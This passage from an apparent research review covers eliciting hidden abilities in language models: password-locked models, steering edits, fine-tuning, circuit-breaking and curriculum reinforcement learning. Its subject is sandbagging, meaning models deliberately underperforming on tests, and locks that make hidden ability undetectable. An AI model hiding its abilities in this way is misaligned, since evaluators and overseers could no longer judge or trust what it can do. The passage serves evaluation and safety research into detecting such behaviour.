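The controls above help explain a gain, but the absence of a gain is harder to interpret. If an edit makes a model solve problems it used to fail, and the solutions did not come from a guiding model, an answer key or the vector itself, the ability must come from the weights. But if the edit does nothing, the model may lack the ability, or the researchers may have picked the wrong direction, layer or strength.

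In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) built steering vectors automatically from labelled datasets and tested them on three models and 18 tasks. The vectors improved behaviour such as avoiding bias, but not performance on tasks that call for intelligence. The models may already have been performing as well as they could on those tasks, or they may have had further ability that vectors built this way don't bring out. The models' starting scores can't show which is true. As Donoway and colleagues point out, a latent ability and an absent one can look the same in a model's answers, and further training can raise the score in both cases.

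One way around this is to take a model that has an ability, hide it on purpose, and see which methods find it again.

### Hiding an ability behind a password

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, which imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. For programming, they trained a capable seven-billion-parameter model to give good answers with the password and poor answers without it. The good answers came from a version of the model tuned for the task, and the poor ones came from the much smaller Pythia-1B. Anyone with the password can check that the model still has the ability.

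The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. On programming and competition mathematics, fine-tuning on four good demonstrations worked almost as well as fine-tuning on 512. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a written solution. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one subject usually restored the ability in the others, even when each subject had its own password.

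Recovery failed in two situations. When the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often far below its own hidden level, however many demonstrations it saw. Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer. On competition mathematics, the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and produced too few good solutions for training to reinforce, although a handful of demonstrations would have unlocked it. A researcher who had tried only reinforcement learning could easily have concluded that the model was bad at mathematics.

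### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods on models with known hidden abilities. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, summarise the verdict: prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the ability, but adding a steering vector could not, and for writing code only fine-tuning worked. ("Sandbagging" means underperforming on a test on purpose.)

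Le and colleagues suspected that the steering had failed because of how it changed the hidden state. Ordinary steering moves every state by the same distance. They instead move every state to the same position along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v + t v

Here v is a unit vector pointing from the average locked state to the average unlocked one, and t is the average position of the unlocked states along v. In one small Qwen model, the locked states were at about −28 and the unlocked ones at about +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position passed roughly +31, about 61% of the way from the locked to the unlocked position, and then jumped. Adding 40 units would bring a typical locked state only to +12, so a researcher who tried that strength would see almost no effect and might give up.

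With this change, editing did about as well as fine-tuning. It recovered nearly all of the hidden accuracy on school science questions across eleven locked models with up to 32 billion parameters. Random directions and random noise in the weights recovered almost nothing. The edit also worked on three models specialised in programming. On a general model, however, it recovered only part of the hidden coding ability and made the unlocked answers worse.

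*Circuit-breaking* makes the password lock harder to bypass through further training that disrupts the model's hidden states on every run unless the password is present. With the password, the model still performed almost normally, so the ability had survived. Without it, all the fixed edits failed, and fine-tuning closed less than a fifth of the performance gap. The results from every method tried would have wrongly suggested that the model lacked the ability.

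The measured recovery also depended on the scoring method. On the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter's group had released, the edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers only checked which answer letter scored highest. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35%.

Le and colleagues' method needs examples of the unlocked state, which someone testing an unfamiliar model may not have. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) used correct answers instead. They took a few dozen questions, set target scores that ranked the correct letter first for each, and searched for one vector that moved the model towards all the targets. They then used the shifted states in place of the unlocked ones. With 40 questions, average accuracy over six locked models rose from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% for fine-tuning.

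On one locked Mistral model, the edit built from genuine unlocked states scored 2%, while the one built from correct answers scored 72%. A locked Qwen model showed the same pattern. The first edit therefore failed on these models because of the method, not because the ability was missing. Where both edits worked, their directions were nearly at right angles, so there was no single "true" direction for a search to find.

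An edit fitted using an answer key may supply answers itself rather than bring out ability the model already has. When Tan and colleagues fitted a vector to a single question, one locked model gave that question's answer letter on 65 of 100 new questions, because the vector had stored the letter. Fitting one vector to many questions prevents this, since no single letter is right for all of them. Even so, the version that matched its targets most exactly scored 92% on the 40 questions it was fitted to and only 61% on new ones.

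### Whether deliberate hiding resembles unused ability

Most of these tests used four-option questions, on which guessing earns 25%. A model that scores 5% must be identifying the right answer fairly reliably and then avoiding it, so an edit only has to reverse that last step. When a base model fails a competition problem, the failure is no evidence of hidden ability, and an edit would have to improve a solution hundreds of tokens long. Greenblatt's locks are a better comparison in this respect, because they imitate a weaker model and include written solutions.

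In one experiment, Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to hide their ability when writing longer, free-form answers, so that no single answer token accounted for the change. In three of the four usable runs, no edit recovered the ability without damaging the text.

Greenblatt and colleagues also caution that a lock may depend on one simple condition, the presence of a password, whereas a model might leave an ability unused for many reasons that vary with the context. They had also trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which probably made the skill easier to bring out than if it had come from pretraining alone. To test whether a lock added late is unusually easy to remove, they trained small networks to apply sequences of simple functions. Networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those locked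 afterwards, though still not many.

How an ability was hidden matters especially for edits. Le and colleagues found that a direction taken from models told to answer wrongly recovered almost none of the hidden ability in models trained to answer wrongly. A direction that unlocks a password-locked model may therefore be of little help in deciding how to edit a base model. Le and colleagues did not test naturally hidden ability.

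In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five versions of a 70-billion-parameter instruct model, some of which hid abilities, and another team had to find out which. Prompting was unreliable. Training on one correct demonstration of the test restored the full performance of every model that was hiding abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to hide anything. Those models had been scoring below what they could do with very little help, perhaps just because of the answer format, which makes them an accidental but more natural case of hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues warn that password locks may be easier to undo than other kinds of hiding.

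Some base models behave a little like locked ones. In Olmo-3-7B, "Okay" after a blank line works much like a password, because training tied good reasoning to that opening. Nobody has found such a cue for the Llama base model. Success rates on locked models probably overstate what edits can bring out in base models in general.

### A direction that tracks correctness without improving it

Locked models are built with a hidden switch. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different question, using a model whose entire training the researchers controlled. If the model's hidden states show whether its reasoning is going well, can an edit use that signal to improve the reasoning?

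Their task, ChainSearch, comes from the numbers round of the television game *Countdown*. The model gets six numbers and must combine some of them to reach a target. It can also write "BACK" to abandon an attempt and return to an earlier set of numbers. In one training example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425. The example first multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450, then uses "BACK" to restore the original six numbers. It then multiplies 10 by 50 to get 500 and subtracts 75 to reach the target. A program can check after each step whether the target is still within reach, so the researchers know exactly when the model goes wrong, which is rarely possible with ordinary mathematics problems.

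A network of three million parameters, trained from scratch on about 800,000 worked searches after a first stage on random ones, solved 71% of new problems. Correctness directions were then built in three ways: by using a linear classifier, by taking the difference between average states in correct and incorrect solutions, and by fitting a vector directly to make correct final answers more likely.

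Towards the end of a solution, the classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.94, which means that it ranked a random successful attempt above a random failed one about 94% of the time. It also did better than chance early on, when the model had written little.

Adding the directions hardly helped. In one comparison on 256 problems, the averaged direction corrected five answers and spoiled four, the fitted vector corrected five and spoiled three, and the classifier's direction corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering at more points changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The fitted vector's net gain of two problems is about 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly −1.4 to +2.9. This range rules out a large improvement from that setting but not a small one.

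A direction can correlate with success without causing it, so pushing a state towards "on track" may not help. It may even do harm if it makes the model continue when it should have backtracked. The signal also shows only that something is wrong, not which step would fix it.

The way the directions were constructed could also be at fault. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that classifiers often find directions that predict a concept well but have little effect on later layers. Restricting the classifiers to directions that do affect later layers made steering for concepts considerably stronger. However, Nwadike and colleagues' edits changed the length of solutions and the use of "BACK", so they were not simply too weak to affect the output.

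The experiment shows that being able to read a correctness signal from hidden states is poor evidence that steering will work, though many papers offer it as a reason to expect success. It doesn't show that the model could have solved the other 29% of the problems. The finding about steering may apply only to fixed directions, since DynaSteer raised accuracy in larger models with vectors that changed with the state.

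### Solving problems that the base model missed

It is harder to construct a model that certainly lacks an ability. Researchers usually use a problem that the model fails on every one of many attempts instead. The model learns nothing from such a problem under ordinary reinforcement learning, because no attempt earns a reward.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, get past this with a procedure that they repeat three times:

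1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes.
2. They choose ten problems that the model solves only rarely and ten just beyond its reach, and train it briefly on solutions that a teacher wrote for them.
3. They run reinforcement learning on a range of problems that includes hard ones but also enough that the model can sometimes solve.

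They tested five models, of which only Qwen2.5-7B is clearly a base model in the strict sense. The table gives its pass@256.

| Test | Base model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 45.6% |
| MATH-500 | 94.1% | 92.4% | 95.9% |

Over all five models, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Cai and colleagues count 538 cases in which an original model failed a problem on every attempt, and the curriculum versions solved 226 of them. The total is approximate because the paper's figures for one instruct model disagree. The counts also imply about 38 cases in which the original model solved a problem and the curriculum version did not. If sampling luck alone explained these changes, losses and gains should be about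 equal.

The original models might have found these solutions with more attempts. Failing all 256 attempts shows, at 95% confidence, only that a model's chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2%. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time. Yue and colleagues, who allowed up to 1,024 attempts, found that Qwen2.5-7B could solve 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. Cai's group found that it solved 12 with 256 attempts, and about 16 after the curriculum. The two groups used different prompts, and lucky guesses become much more common with 1,024 attempts, but the comparison suggests that the original model could have matched the curriculum's gain with more attempts.

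*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) has an even clearer example of the problem. A small model failed each of two programming tasks 64 times out of 64. After it was trained on its own reviews of its failed attempts, its success rates rose to 1.75% and 3.29%. At those rates, even the trained model would fail 64 times in a row about 32% and 12% of the time.

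Cai's method also adds a teacher's solutions to reinforcement learning. There are only 20 per round, but they bring in outside information. Edits recovered little of the gain in distilled models, which also learn from a teacher, so an edit might not be able to reproduce some of what the curriculum adds.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, avoid both guessing and a teacher by inventing a small programming language for puzzles in which a factory sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The prompt explains the language's rules, but no model could have seen the language in training. On one family of puzzles, the instruct model Qwen3-4B solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. If all the problems were equally hard, these 12,800 failures would put the chance of success on any one attempt below about one in 4,000.

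The model learned nothing when it was rewarded only for complete solutions, so the researchers first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model solved under 1% of the problems. Then its success rate rose suddenly, and it eventually solved the whole family of problems.

This is better evidence of a new ability than the AIME results, but the objection about the budget still partly applies. At 768 attempts per step, those 450 steps include about 345,000 attempts, so training could find by chance a solution that 12,800 samples would miss. The skill may also be a new combination of old ones, such as following rules and matching patterns. In another run, the model mastered these puzzles after practice on a related pattern-matching family, but not after practice on an equally difficult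 family about reading numbers. On a harder family, the model stayed at zero even when training gave partial credit.

### What a failed edit says about a model's upper limit

If an edit produces no gain, an evaluator can report that this edit, with these settings, did not raise the score by more than a stated amount. The best score from any method so far is still a lower bound on what the model can do. It is a reasonable estimate of the upper limit only if the methods used would probably have revealed any greater ability.

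Locked models can help check whether a failed edit is evidence that the original model lacks the ability. The evaluator hides a similar ability in a copy of the same model, then applies the same edit with the same amount of tuning. If the edit fails on the copy too, its failure on the original is very weak evidence that the ability is missing. If it succeeds on the copy, the original probably doesn't have an ability hidden in that particular way. The test can't rule out a different kind of lock, as the circuit-broken models show, or an ability that no single change can turn on.

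Repeated sampling and brief fine-tuning on good demonstrations strengthen the estimate of hidden ability because they fail for different reasons than edits do. In these comparisons, fine-tuning revealed hidden ability more reliably than prompting or ordinary steering. But fine-tuning can also teach new ability, so it is less certain that a gain came from what the model already had. Whether the ability was already there matters less to an evaluator who wants to know what someone with access to the weights could make the model do. The puzzle model went from no successes in 12,800 attempts to solving the whole family of puzzles, and a test limited to edits of the original model could have missed that possibility.
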